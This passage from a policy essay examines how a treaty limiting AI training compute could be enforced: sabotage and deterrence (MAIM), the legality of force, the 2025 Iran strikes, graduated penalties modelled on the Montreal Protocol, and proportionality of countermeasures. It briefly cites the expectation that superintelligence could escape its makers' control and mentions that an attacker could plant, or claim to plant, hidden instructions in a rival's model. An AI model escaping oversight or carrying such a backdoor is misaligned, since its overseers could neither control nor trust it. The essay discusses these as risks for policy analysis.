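Even when a limit is clear, states have to know when a rival has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections.

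MIRI thought that last step was circular, because a state would use the threat to win inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry it out. A government could still demand inspections on suspicion alone, but it would then be threatening projects that might be harmless. A treaty that begins with inspections avoids the problem for its members, but not for non-members or for hidden sites, which intelligence services may miss if the sites are no bigger than the hidden cluster.

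Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the current one. MIRI noted that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines within its reach. In the tabletop exercises MIRI described, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never halted them. If the hidden cluster lost half its chips halfway through the run, the other half could finish from a saved copy in under six more days, a delay of just under three.

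Rehman and colleagues added that the threat of attack might not deter a state even if an attack would work. The state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it attacked, so it may as well try. For example, a state that secretly risks $300 million of chips for a model it values at $3 billion has reason to go ahead unless it thinks the chance of losing everything is above 90 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because a state that expects it must spend money on protection instead of research. If that state refuses to negotiate through several rounds of escalation, its rivals also learn that its intentions are hostile. Delaney noted that an attacker could also claim to have planted hidden instructions in a model, so that the owner could not trust the model with military work. These replies make a reasonable case that sabotage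 would slow a race. To enforce a treaty that bans a particular training run, however, sabotage would have to prevent the run from finishing, because a run that finishes three days late still breaks the limit.

### Escalation to war

If sabotage only delays a project, a determined government may move on to larger attacks. MIRI expected MAIM to drift from denial towards punishment, with threats against targets unrelated to AI. The RAND researchers thought neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They warned that each government would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the victim might mistake a limited attack for the start of a general one.

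Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this danger comes from the race itself, because states that fear a rival's superintelligence will consider attacking it anyway. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might even prefer open war. They think a known sequence of steps from minor to severe sabotage would give both sides chances to stop. They are right that refusing to discuss sabotage won't remove the motive for it, but a public policy of attacking could also frighten a rival into striking first or moving its chips out of reach.

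*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a country gaining a lead in AI suddenly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects the lead to come gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. He therefore recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and protect its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over restricting the pace of AI.

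Hiding and dispersing chips would make them more resilient and surprise attacks less tempting, but it conflicts with enforcing a compute limit, which depends on declared sites. Delaney pointed out that a government that wants sabotage to remain possible should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the strongest cybersecurity. Few governments would agree to stay vulnerable unless they were confident that their rivals were equally vulnerable.

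### Self-defence against a training run

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly that states may have to act in self-defence before it exists.

Many lawyers and governments accept that a state may use force shortly before an attack begins. The usual test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under this test, the need to act must be so urgent that the state has no other choice and no time to deliberate. The United States and Britain now favour a broader test, which also considers how grave the threat is and whether there will be another chance to stop it. The International Court of Justice has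 never settled the question. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, years before Iraq could have built a weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

A training run is further from an armed attack than a reactor is. Under the broader test, an attacker could argue that nobody will be able to act once a rival has superintelligence. It would still need evidence that the rival intended to attack, and a FLOP count does not show intent. The main danger the draft addresses is also hard to describe as an armed attack, because MIRI expects superintelligence to escape its makers' control, which would be an accident that no state intended.

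International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers, which would suit an accident better. Necessity can excuse some breaches, but not aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja think norms will change once governments understand the stakes, and suggest that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. Law changes through what states do and accept, but bombing a data centre to stop a training run would currently very probably be illegal without the Security Council's approval.

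A limited cyber operation against a treaty party is easier to defend. It might qualify as a countermeasure if it only paused the training run, caused no physical damage and ended when the state complied. That argument fails against a state outside the treaty, because it has not broken any commitment.

### Consent and states outside the treaty

Parties might be able to make Protective Actions lawful by agreeing to them in advance. A government can consent to foreign forces on its territory, and some treaties come close to giving that consent in advance. Since 2004, Liberia has allowed the United States to board Liberian-flagged ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction if Liberia does not respond to a request within two hours. A similar clause could cover ships smuggling AI chips.

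States could also consent in advance, by treaty, to the use of military force against them. The 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's independence gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to take action if the island's constitutional order broke down. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, but Cyprus denied that the treaty permitted force, and the dispute is unresolved. The African Union's founding treaty lets the organisation intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes, but it has never used that clause.

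Many lawyers think a government must consent to force at the time it is used, and a government that resists an attack has plainly withdrawn any earlier consent. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Consent could be more useful if each party asked the Executive Council in advance to disable that party's chips after a verified breach, since this would not require an armed attack.

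Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. The MIRI draft can settle how its members treat one another after they attack a non-party, but it cannot give them a right to attack or remove the victim's right to defend itself. The same problem arises with a state that has withdrawn. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which faced UN sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own powers, and they did not involve force.

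### The strikes on Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for Protective Actions. Israel began bombing on 13 June. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. The table compares the campaign with the conditions in Article XII.

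| Condition in Article XII | June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Credible evidence | The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its duties on 12 June. American intelligence had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. |
| Last resort | Years of sanctions came first, but Israel attacked two days before a planned round of American talks with Iran. |
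| Limited aims | The United States hit three nuclear sites. Israel also hit military commanders, the state broadcaster and a prison. |
| Public statement | President Trump announced the American strikes the same night, and his government wrote to the Security Council within a week. |
| Stopping once the threat has gone | The fighting ended before anyone had verified what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. |

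In its letter to the Security Council, the United States claimed self-defence, including the defence of Israel. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, writing about Israel's first strikes, found that the public evidence did not show an imminent Iranian attack. The Security Council condemned neither the United States nor Israel, but this is little evidence that the strikes were legal, because the United States and its allies Britain and France hold vetoes.

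Estimates of the delay varied. Within days of the strikes, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a few months, with low confidence. In July the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years, probably closer to two. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Officials in Washington had reason to exaggerate the damage, but the agency made its early estimate before anyone could study the underground sites properly. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second, much larger attack on Iran, so nobody can now observe how long the first strikes alone would have delayed the programme.

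The bombing had a clearer effect on inspections. Before the war, inspectors were visiting Fordow and Natanz, and the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left two days later. Some returned in August. By November 2025 they had made about a dozen visits to undamaged sites, but none to the three that the United States had bombed, and the IAEA could no longer say where the uranium was. The return of UN sanctions that September also damaged cooperation.

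Using force can also interrupt inspections, as it did in Iraq. UN inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed the country for four days over its obstruction of their work, and did not return for almost four years. But force has sometimes ended a programme. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, apparently with North Korean help, and Syria never rebuilt it.

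Syria had one reactor and could not easily replace it, while Iran made its own centrifuges and kept its scientists and much of its uranium. A state that imports all its AI chips is closer to Syria's position, provided that exports to it stay blocked after the strike. If it could smuggle in chips as fast as China did in 2024, according to the central estimate, it would replace 10,000 of them in less than four weeks. China designs and makes AI chips and has far more data centres than Iran had enrichment plants. An attack there would probably cause a shorter delay at a much greater risk of war, and the treaty could lose the inspectors it needs to find the next cluster.

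## How penalties can be graduated

Most breaches of a compute treaty would call for a penalty far milder than an attack on a data centre. A treaty can graduate its penalties in two ways. A schedule sets a penalty in advance for each kind of breach, so that a state faces a lighter penalty for submitting a register late than for a secret training run. A sequence starts with a mild penalty and adds harsher ones if the breach continues or recurs. The fines in the EU's AI Act are mostly a schedule, because the maximum depends on which duty was breached. New York's higher maximum for later violations is a short sequence.

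The MIRI draft contains only parts of either design. Once its Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI lets the Council require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues don't specify which response applies to which violation. Article IX requires domestic penalties for restricted research to be proportionate to the severity of the violation, but gives no scale. For cloud companies that fail to check who their customers are, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest penalties that rise from fines to bans on access and possibly prosecution.

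### The case for starting low

Some breaches are mistakes, so a treaty that applies its harshest penalty to every breach will punish states that meant to comply. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has had several apparent mistakes. In 1995 the figures for Kuwait and Lebanon suggested that each country consumed too much of these chemicals per person to keep the easier terms for developing countries. Kuwait blamed a typing error and Lebanon disputed the population statistics, according to Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*. Both corrected their data and stayed below the limit. The corrections benefited both countries, so they don't prove that the errors were innocent, but removing the easier terms immediately would have left no time to check.

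Harsh penalties for small breaches also remove the reason not to commit large ones. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler observed that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call the extra deterrence from each increase in punishment marginal deterrence. Suppose a state that hides 10,000 chips has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, whether or not it also trains a forbidden model on them. If the penalty is $1 billion in lost trade in both cases, hiding the chips has an expected cost of $500 million and the training run adds nothing. If the penalty is $300 million for hiding the chips and $1 billion for hiding them and training on them, the run adds $350 million to the expected cost.

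California's "three strikes" law of 1994 imposed at least 25 years in prison for a third felony, even a fairly minor one, on people with two serious convictions. The economist Radha Iyengar estimated in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008) that people facing a third strike committed about 28 per cent fewer crimes, but that the crimes they did commit were 9 percentage points more likely to be violent. The law therefore deterred crime overall but gave people less reason to choose a lesser one. Governments don't decide as street criminals do, but a state that has already hidden its chips faces a similar choice about whether to use them.

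Mild penalties are also easier to impose. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to avoid it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many examples of mild penalties in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of communities that had shared water, forests or pasture for generations. In one Japanese village, guards who caught someone cutting grass too early would demand some cash and saké. Serious offenders could lose their rights to the commons or be banished. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, taken as a group. The comparison with states is loose, because villagers meet every day and can't easily leave.

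The ozone treaty is evidence that states accept a mild procedure. Victor found that governments had never used the formal dispute procedures in environmental treaties, despite many breaches. Yet every country that had trouble phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals had volunteered to discuss it with the ozone treaty's compliance committee. States have more reason to come forward if they expect help and a timetable than if they expect an embargo.

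The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that mild measures work because regulators can resort to harsher ones. They drew enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. Regulators would mostly rely on persuasion because companies would know that harsher penalties could follow. Victor reached a similar conclusion about the ozone treaty. When the treaty's committee invited nine countries in 1993 to explain their missing data, six came, and five supplied the data at the meeting or shortly before. Mauritania supplied its data almost at once after a threat to cut off its funding.

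Those numbers are small, and supplying data takes little effort. Stronger evidence comes from American factories, where the Environmental Protection Agency inspects repeat polluters more often and fines them more heavily. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020) that pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher if penalties ignored a plant's record. The figure comes from a model fitted to enforcement data, not an experiment, but it suggests that escalating penalties can achieve much more than the same fine every time.

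### The Montreal Protocol and Russia

The ozone treaty's procedure is a useful model because it has dealt with real breaches for more than 30 years. The rules are in *Annex II* (1998), published by the United Nations Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. When one state complains about another, the secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint, and the accused state normally has three months to reply. The file must reach the ten-state Implementation Committee within six months of the complaint. The committee looks for an amicable solution and sends recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides. An accused state may join the committee's discussion but may not help draft its recommendations. A state that cannot comply despite its best efforts may also report itself.

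The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three possible responses. The parties can provide assistance, such as money, training or technology. They can also issue a caution or suspend specific rights under the treaty, including those concerning trade, production and access to its funding.

Russia's case began in May 1995, when its prime minister warned that the country might not meet its obligations. Russia was due to stop using CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, on 1 January 1996. Victor reports that Russia and four other former communist countries wanted a five-year grace period. The committee instead told Russia to produce a plan for returning to compliance, with regular reviews.

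That December the parties combined help with restrictions. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* recommended international aid for Russia, but if questions arose about Russia's reports or actions, it would have to settle them with the committee before receiving payments. Russia could export the chemicals to other former Soviet states in the treaty if it prevented their re-export. Victor thought this export restriction might be the treaty's first substantial trade sanction. Russia objected to it but began applying export controls in July 1996, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

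The parties formally found Russia in breach later that year and kept its aid conditional, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25*. In 1998 they issued a caution. Under that decision, also published by the Secretariat, the parties would treat Russia as a party in good standing and continue its aid as long as it met commitments with set deadlines. If it failed, they would consider suspending its rights. That October, ten donor countries committed $19 million to closing Russian CFC factories, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund (edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*).

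Russia still missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but it ended CFC production on 20 December 2000, almost five years after the original deadline. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* noted the missed targets and the end of production, and suspended none of Russia's rights. The factories' owners received the donors' money only after the closures were confirmed, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

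The conditional money probably had more effect than the caution, since Russia missed two years of targets after being cautioned. Victor judged in 1996 that the list of possible measures had no effect on countries' behaviour. He gave more credit to the combination of publicity, discussion and economic pressure.

The procedure remains gentle. The parties have deferred a finding against Saint Lucia over HFCs, climate-warming chemicals that the treaty now also limits. EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, was deeply concerned by the country's reported consumption, but still asked for assistance for a group of 14 countries, 11 of which had exceeded their baselines by at least 25 per cent. Reporting has become much more reliable. In 1995 about half the parties had not yet filed their data for 1993, while the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8* counted 170 of 198 parties that had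 reported their 2024 data on time, and 194 that had reported a month later. Much of this improvement came from the treaty's funding, which Victor found had done more than the committee to improve reporting by developing countries.

A compute treaty could copy the offer of help for states that lack the staff to count and register their chips. Help would make little difference to a government that had hidden a cluster on purpose. Paying that government to give up the chips might work, but it would also reward the breach and could encourage other states to hide chips.

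### A training run that ends before the second step

A sequence of penalties needs enough time for a second step. If the state with the hidden cluster received a warning on the first day of its six-day training run and had a week to respond, it would finish the run before the deadline. If the deadline were published, the state could use it to decide how large a cluster to build, since 100,000 chips could complete the same run in about 14 hours. Responses under the ozone treaty can be slow because each month of CFC production adds only a little to the damage, but a training run can produce a forbidden model in days, and the state can then keep it permanently.

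Supporters of graduated penalties can reply that the sequence doesn't have to start with a warning. A treaty can specify where it starts, so a suspected training run above the compute ceiling would lead straight to an interim freeze. This is an order to stop using the chips and leave everything in place while inspectors establish the facts. Because a freeze isn't a finding of guilt, it can be based on weaker evidence than a penalty requires. The US Commerce Department already has a similar power over exporters. To prevent an imminent violation, it can deny a company's export privileges for up to 180 days without hearing the company first.

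The MIRI draft has no clear equivalent. The Executive Council can restrict a state's AI activities under Article XI only after it finds a violation. A host has 24 hours to admit inspectors, during which officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But the chips can keep running, and the hidden cluster would complete another 17 per cent of its run in that time.

Inspectors on site would stop the run, seal a saved copy of the model, disconnect the chips from outside networks and cut the fast links between them. A freeze 48 hours into the run would leave the total compute used at about 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, below the ceiling of 10²⁴. If the run turned out to be lawful, its owner could resume it from the saved copy.

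Mistaken freezes would be fairly cheap. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 10,000 chips for a week would cost about $3.4 million. A freeze is worth ordering if the expected harm it would prevent exceeds the expected cost of stopping a lawful run. If the parties valued the harm at $100 million, a probability of a little over 3 per cent that the run was forbidden would be enough. The $100 million is only an example, but this threshold would stay low across a wide range of values.

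A low standard of evidence would tempt rivals to make false accusations. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each led to a week's freeze of the same data centre, it would be idle for 20 weeks. A treaty could limit this by ending each freeze after seven days unless inspectors had found evidence of a breach, and by requiring new evidence before another freeze at the same site. It could also make the accusing state pay the $3.4 million if its claim proved baseless. Honest mistakes would have to be exempt, or states would hesitate to report what they knew.

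Operating licences could stop chips without anyone entering the site. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a firmware version could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced state might tamper with it or forge licences. Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option, in which the United States and China install switches that can permanently shut down each other's clusters. These switches are poorly suited to an interim freeze, because a false alarm would destroy about $300 million of chips instead of leaving them idle for a week.

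The reply therefore works well for declared sites and for chips that need licences, but not if the hiding state owns unlicensed chips and keeps inspectors out. In that case the order would not stop anything, although ignoring it would make an innocent explanation much harder to believe.

### Time to adapt

Even when there is time to raise penalties in several steps, a state that expects harsher measures can prepare for them. Hufbauer and colleagues advised governments to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength, because gradual tightening gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally support at home. The American chip controls had this weakness. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which the US government had left unblocked for a year.

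Suppose a state is hiding a cluster of 10,000 chips and can buy 10,000 more each month. If a treaty allows two months for a warning and two more for a fine before deliveries stop, the state could have 50,000 chips by then. The warning and the fine would have done more harm than good, because a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 58 days instead of about 292.

If governments impose a full embargo on the first day, a state that broke the agreement loses little more by starting another training run. After a serious breach, they should probably stop only chip deliveries and foreign cloud services at once, since a state can stockpile chips and use rented computing immediately. They could keep financial measures, travel bans and the loss of existing hardware in reserve. They could also lengthen the delivery ban with each repeated breach, which wouldn't let the state stockpile more chips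 in the meantime.

### An illustrative schedule

The table combines a schedule and a sequence for the five breaches ranked earlier. Each deadline is the time the state has to comply before the next step. The table is an illustration, not a proposal from any government or draft treaty, and the deadlines are rough judgements.

| Breach | First response | Deadline | Next step | Condition for lifting |
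|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Reminder and an offer of help | 14 days | Inspectors count the chips at the state's expense; no new chip deliveries until they finish | Complete register |
| False report | Recount of the site; pause in approvals for monitored runs | 7 days to explain and correct it | No chip deliveries | Recount matches the register; two accurate updates follow |
| Undeclared cluster | Interim freeze; no chip deliveries | 48 hours to declare the cluster and admit inspectors | No foreign cloud services; chips go to a declared site under seal | National chip count; six months without another breach |
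| Refused inspection | Interim freeze of the site's chips; no chip deliveries | 24 hours to admit inspectors | No foreign cloud services; no approvals for monitored runs anywhere in the country | Full access, including to records from the period of refusal |
| Prohibited training run | Interim freeze; no chip deliveries or foreign cloud services | One hour to stop the run | Loss of the cluster; asset freezes and travel bans on those responsible | Surrender of the model and all known copies; 12 months of extra inspections |

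The deadlines get shorter as the breaches become more serious, because a day's delay matters more during a training run than during a dispute about paperwork. A state that reported its own mistake and had already stopped the breach could begin with a warning in any row. A second deliberate breach within three years could go straight to the next step.

Each type of violation needs a maximum penalty. Without one, a state that kept missing filing dates would eventually face the same penalty as a state that trained a forbidden model, and the penalties would no longer deter it from the more serious violation. Late reports should therefore never lead to more than a compulsory count of the state's chips and a pause in deliveries. If the count found an undeclared cluster, the state would face the penalties for that violation.

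States could also exploit the schedule by dividing a large breach into small ones. For example, a state might hide a single cluster by filing three false reports about neighbouring buildings. Inspectors should add together sites that share an owner, a network or a training project before deciding which row of the schedule applies.

### How penalties come down

A state has little reason to comply if the penalty will continue anyway. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions on Iraq should end once it had met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors the following year. Iraq had obstructed inspectors long before the speech, so Albright's position was not the only cause, but it gave Saddam Hussein's government one less reason to comply.

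A treaty should therefore specify in advance how a party can cure a breach. Filing the register may be enough to cure a late report. The ozone treaty's parties took a similar view after Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of restricted chemicals in 2009 to a country outside the relevant parts of the treaty. They decided no further action was necessary because Russia had introduced measures to ensure compliance, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27*.

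Requiring only a return to compliance is too weak a penalty for a deliberate breach. A state could hide a cluster, declare it on the day inspectors found it and lose almost nothing. A minimum term, such as the six months in the table, would keep the penalty in force even if the state cured the breach sooner. The treaty itself would have to set that term, because the general law of countermeasures requires a state to end its countermeasures as soon as the wrongdoer complies.

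Someone also has to verify that the violator has fixed the breach. After the donors had paid for the Russian factory closures, the World Bank planned to monitor the sites for another five years. The GEF released its wider support for Russia's phase-out in stages, with monitoring to verify progress. A compute treaty could likewise restore chip deliveries in stages as inspectors confirm compliance. Suppliers might first replace failed chips, which would not enlarge the cluster, then allow small orders after six months of clean inspections and normal trade after a year.

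Partial relief rewards a government for taking the first step while leaving it a reason to take the next. The UN Security Council did this with Libya, which it had sanctioned in 1992 for refusing to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The Council suspended the sanctions when Libya surrendered the men in April 1999, and ended them in 2003 after Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to compensate the families. If a government breaks the agreement again, resuming suspended measures should be quicker than negotiating new ones, and a snapback clause could make their return automatic.

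Review dates keep a penalty from continuing through neglect, but the parties must decide what happens if they can't agree at the review. For years after 2015, the EU's main economic sanctions on Russia ran for six months at a time, and every member state had to approve each extension. A country under such sanctions may hope to end them by winning over one member. If a penalty instead continues until every member agrees to lift it, one hostile member can keep it in place after the breach has ended. For the minor breaches in the table, the penalty could end automatically 30 days after inspectors confirm that the breach has been fixed. For a prohibited run, it could continue until the parties vote to lift it, with a review every six months and published reasons for any refusal.

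The condition for lifting a penalty is hardest to verify after a completed training run. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't prove that nobody kept another copy of the model. If a treaty required such proof, the penalty would never end, and the state would have no reason to surrender the copies it had. A compromise is to add extra inspections for a year, during which inspectors could look for signs that someone was using or improving a hidden copy on a large cluster.

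## When a penalty is proportionate

A schedule can rank penalties in a sensible order and still set all of them too high or too low. Governments and courts usually say that a penalty should be proportionate, but they use the word for three different tests:

- Under the matching test, a penalty should be about as large as the injury from the breach.
- Under the mildest-means test, it should be no harsher than it needs to be to make the violator comply.
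- Under the balancing test, the harm it prevents should justify the harm it does.

A penalty can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a state refuses to admit inspectors to a site, and other states spend $10 million watching the site from outside. A trade restriction that costs the state $10 million passes the matching test. If the state would open the site after losing $2 million, the same restriction fails the mildest-means test. If the state would hold out until it had lost $50 million, only a penalty of $50 million, five times the injury, would work. Whether that penalty passes the balancing test depends on what the state might be doing inside the site and who else the penalty would hurt.

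### The law on countermeasures

International law limits the size of countermeasures, such as breaking a chip supply treaty to pressure a violator. It sets no such limit on retorsion, so an exporter that never promised to supply chips can stop selling them even over a trivial breach.

Article 51 of the International Law Commission's articles requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. This is mainly the matching test, but injury means more than financial loss. According to the official commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, the importance of the broken rule also counts, and the position of other affected states may too.

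Article 50 rules out some countermeasures however serious the breach, including those that involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The commentary in the United Nations' *Countermeasures* cites a UN committee that distinguished pressuring a country's governing elite from inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people.

Two cases show how judges apply the matching test. In 1978 Pan Am planned to fly from the American west coast to Paris, moving its passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. France thought its aviation treaty with the United States didn't allow the change of aircraft and refused to let the passengers disembark in Paris. The United States responded by banning French airlines from flying to its west coast via Montreal, but the two governments agreed to arbitration before the ban took effect.

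The arbitral tribunal in the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) upheld the American ban, even though it would have hurt the French airlines somewhat more than France had hurt Pan Am. The tribunal required only "some degree of equivalence", which it thought it could judge only roughly. It also gave weight to the principle at stake, because the United States had similar aviation treaties with many other countries. The tribunal warned that countermeasures can escalate a dispute, and said they should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". One of the three arbitrators had serious doubts about the decision to uphold the ban.

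The International Court of Justice (1997) was stricter in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube together. Hungary suspended and then abandoned its part of the work in 1989. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water into a canal that fed its own power station. The Court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty, but it found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river both countries had a right to use.

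The Court also held that Czechoslovakia had done nothing wrong by building the works on its own territory, because it could still have abandoned them. By the same reasoning, a state that collects chips has not yet carried out a forbidden training run. A compute treaty that penalises preparation must therefore make preparation itself a breach. The MIRI draft does this by requiring states to register clusters and report runs in advance.

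A countermeasure is easier to defend if it concerns the same subject as the breach, as the American flight ban did. Suspending a chip supply treaty in response to a forbidden training run would therefore be easier to defend than closing a shared river.

Tribunals sometimes also apply the mildest-means test. Mexico taxed soft drinks sweetened with corn syrup and defended the tax as a response to American breaches of the North American trade agreement. In 2007 an investment tribunal rejected this defence, partly because Mexico could have pressed the United States without harming foreign investors. But a measure that passes this test can still be too large. The United Nations commentary treats the limit in Article 51 as partly independent of what compliance requires, so a $50 million countermeasure might be unlawful even if nothing smaller would open the site.

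Countermeasures are meant to bring about compliance, not to punish. After a training run has finished, a state may still use them to make the violator repair the breach, for example by surrendering the model. If a state breaks a supply treaty in response to a supposed breach, and the accused state turns out to have kept the rules, the accuser has itself broken the law.

### Retaliation in trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires a much closer match between penalty and harm. If a member keeps a trade barrier that the WTO has found unlawful, the injured member can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. The retaliation must be "equivalent" to the benefits the injured member has lost, as USTR, the American government's trade office, stated in a dispute over duties on South Korean washing machines.

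South Korea asked to retaliate by $711 million a year, but the arbitrators allowed only $84.81 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WTO awards S.Korea US$85 million against US over washing machine tariffs* (2019). Much of the gap came from different assumptions about what would have happened without the breach. South Korea assumed that the United States would have imposed no duties. The arbitrators thought it could have lawfully imposed smaller anti-dumping duties, because the unlawful part was the method of calculation. With a lawful method, Samsung's duty would have fallen from 9.29 per cent to zero and LG's from 13.02 per cent to a figure the arbitrators kept confidential. They then estimated how much more the two companies would have sold, which produced $74.4 million, and added $10.41 million for anti-subsidy duties, according to the American Society of International Law.

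Parties to a trade dispute can differ by a factor of five over the size of a loss, even when they have prices and customs records to work from. After the United States failed to correct its unlawful duties on Spanish olives, the EU asked for €31.5 million a year, and the United States argued that anything above €6.1 million would be excessive, DeAndreis wrote in *Olive Oil Times*. In October 2025 an arbitrator allowed $13.64 million, Air Freight News reported.

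A compute treaty could not copy the WTO rule unchanged. WTO arbitrators count only losses that occur after the offending member's deadline to comply, which often falls a year or so after the ruling. A six-day training run would finish long before that deadline, so the permitted retaliation would be zero.

### Measuring a breach that has hurt nobody

If a state secretly trains a model that exceeds the agreed limit but never uses it, no other country loses money, territory or lives. The other parties have still suffered a legal injury, because they had a right to have the limit respected. But if the penalty had to match the physical and financial damage, it would be close to nothing, as it would be for a drunk driver who got home safely.

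One alternative is to match the penalty to the expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose the run raises the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. The expected harm is 8 deaths if the chance rises by one in a billion, and 800,000 deaths if it rises by one in 10,000. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these figures, and Scher and colleagues proposed a low limit partly because of that uncertainty.

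A training run of a given size also becomes riskier as algorithms improve, so a penalty that is proportionate now might be far too mild in three years.

The washing machine award contained a more practical idea, a formula that South Korea could apply to similar American tariffs in future. Parties to a compute treaty could agree on a formula before anyone breaks the limit. If a state lost one month of chip deliveries for every 10²³ FLOP above the limit, the run on the hidden cluster would mean losing ten months of deliveries. The formula would measure the size of the breach, not the harm, so the parties would have to revise it as algorithms improved. But they wouldn't have to settle how dangerous a particular model was before responding.

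### A run at twice the limit

Two hypothetical training runs each use about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the Strict Threshold, and produce equally capable models. In the first, a declared laboratory plans to stay just under the limit, but its engineers count each paired multiplication and addition as one operation instead of two. They notice the error after the run has finished, and their government reports it the same day. The second is the secret run on the hidden cluster.

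| Test | Run by mistake | Run on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Deletion of the model and the cost of a recount, since the breach was innocent and did no damage | A long stop on chip deliveries, since the state broke the treaty's central rule and hid what it had done |
| Mildest means | A request to delete the model, since the state is already cooperating | A stop on chip deliveries until the state admits inspectors and surrenders the model, with harsher measures only if it refuses |
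| Balancing | Closer checks on future counts, since a harsh penalty would discourage other states from reporting mistakes | A penalty large enough to discourage other hidden runs, as long as it does little harm to outsiders |

All three tests support a mild response to the mistake. They give different results for the deliberate run if the state surrenders everything as soon as inspectors find the cluster. The mildest-means test would then require the penalty to end that day, although the state had gambled on never being caught. The matching test would still allow a substantial penalty. Under the balancing test, the penalty would depend on how many other governments might try the same thing.

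A year without new chips seems a defensible penalty for the deliberate run, even if the state surrenders at once. The measure concerns the same subject as the breach, the exporter can reverse it, and it harms few people outside the state's AI programme. The treaty can set that minimum term because special rules that states have agreed override the Commission's articles.

### The argument from extinction

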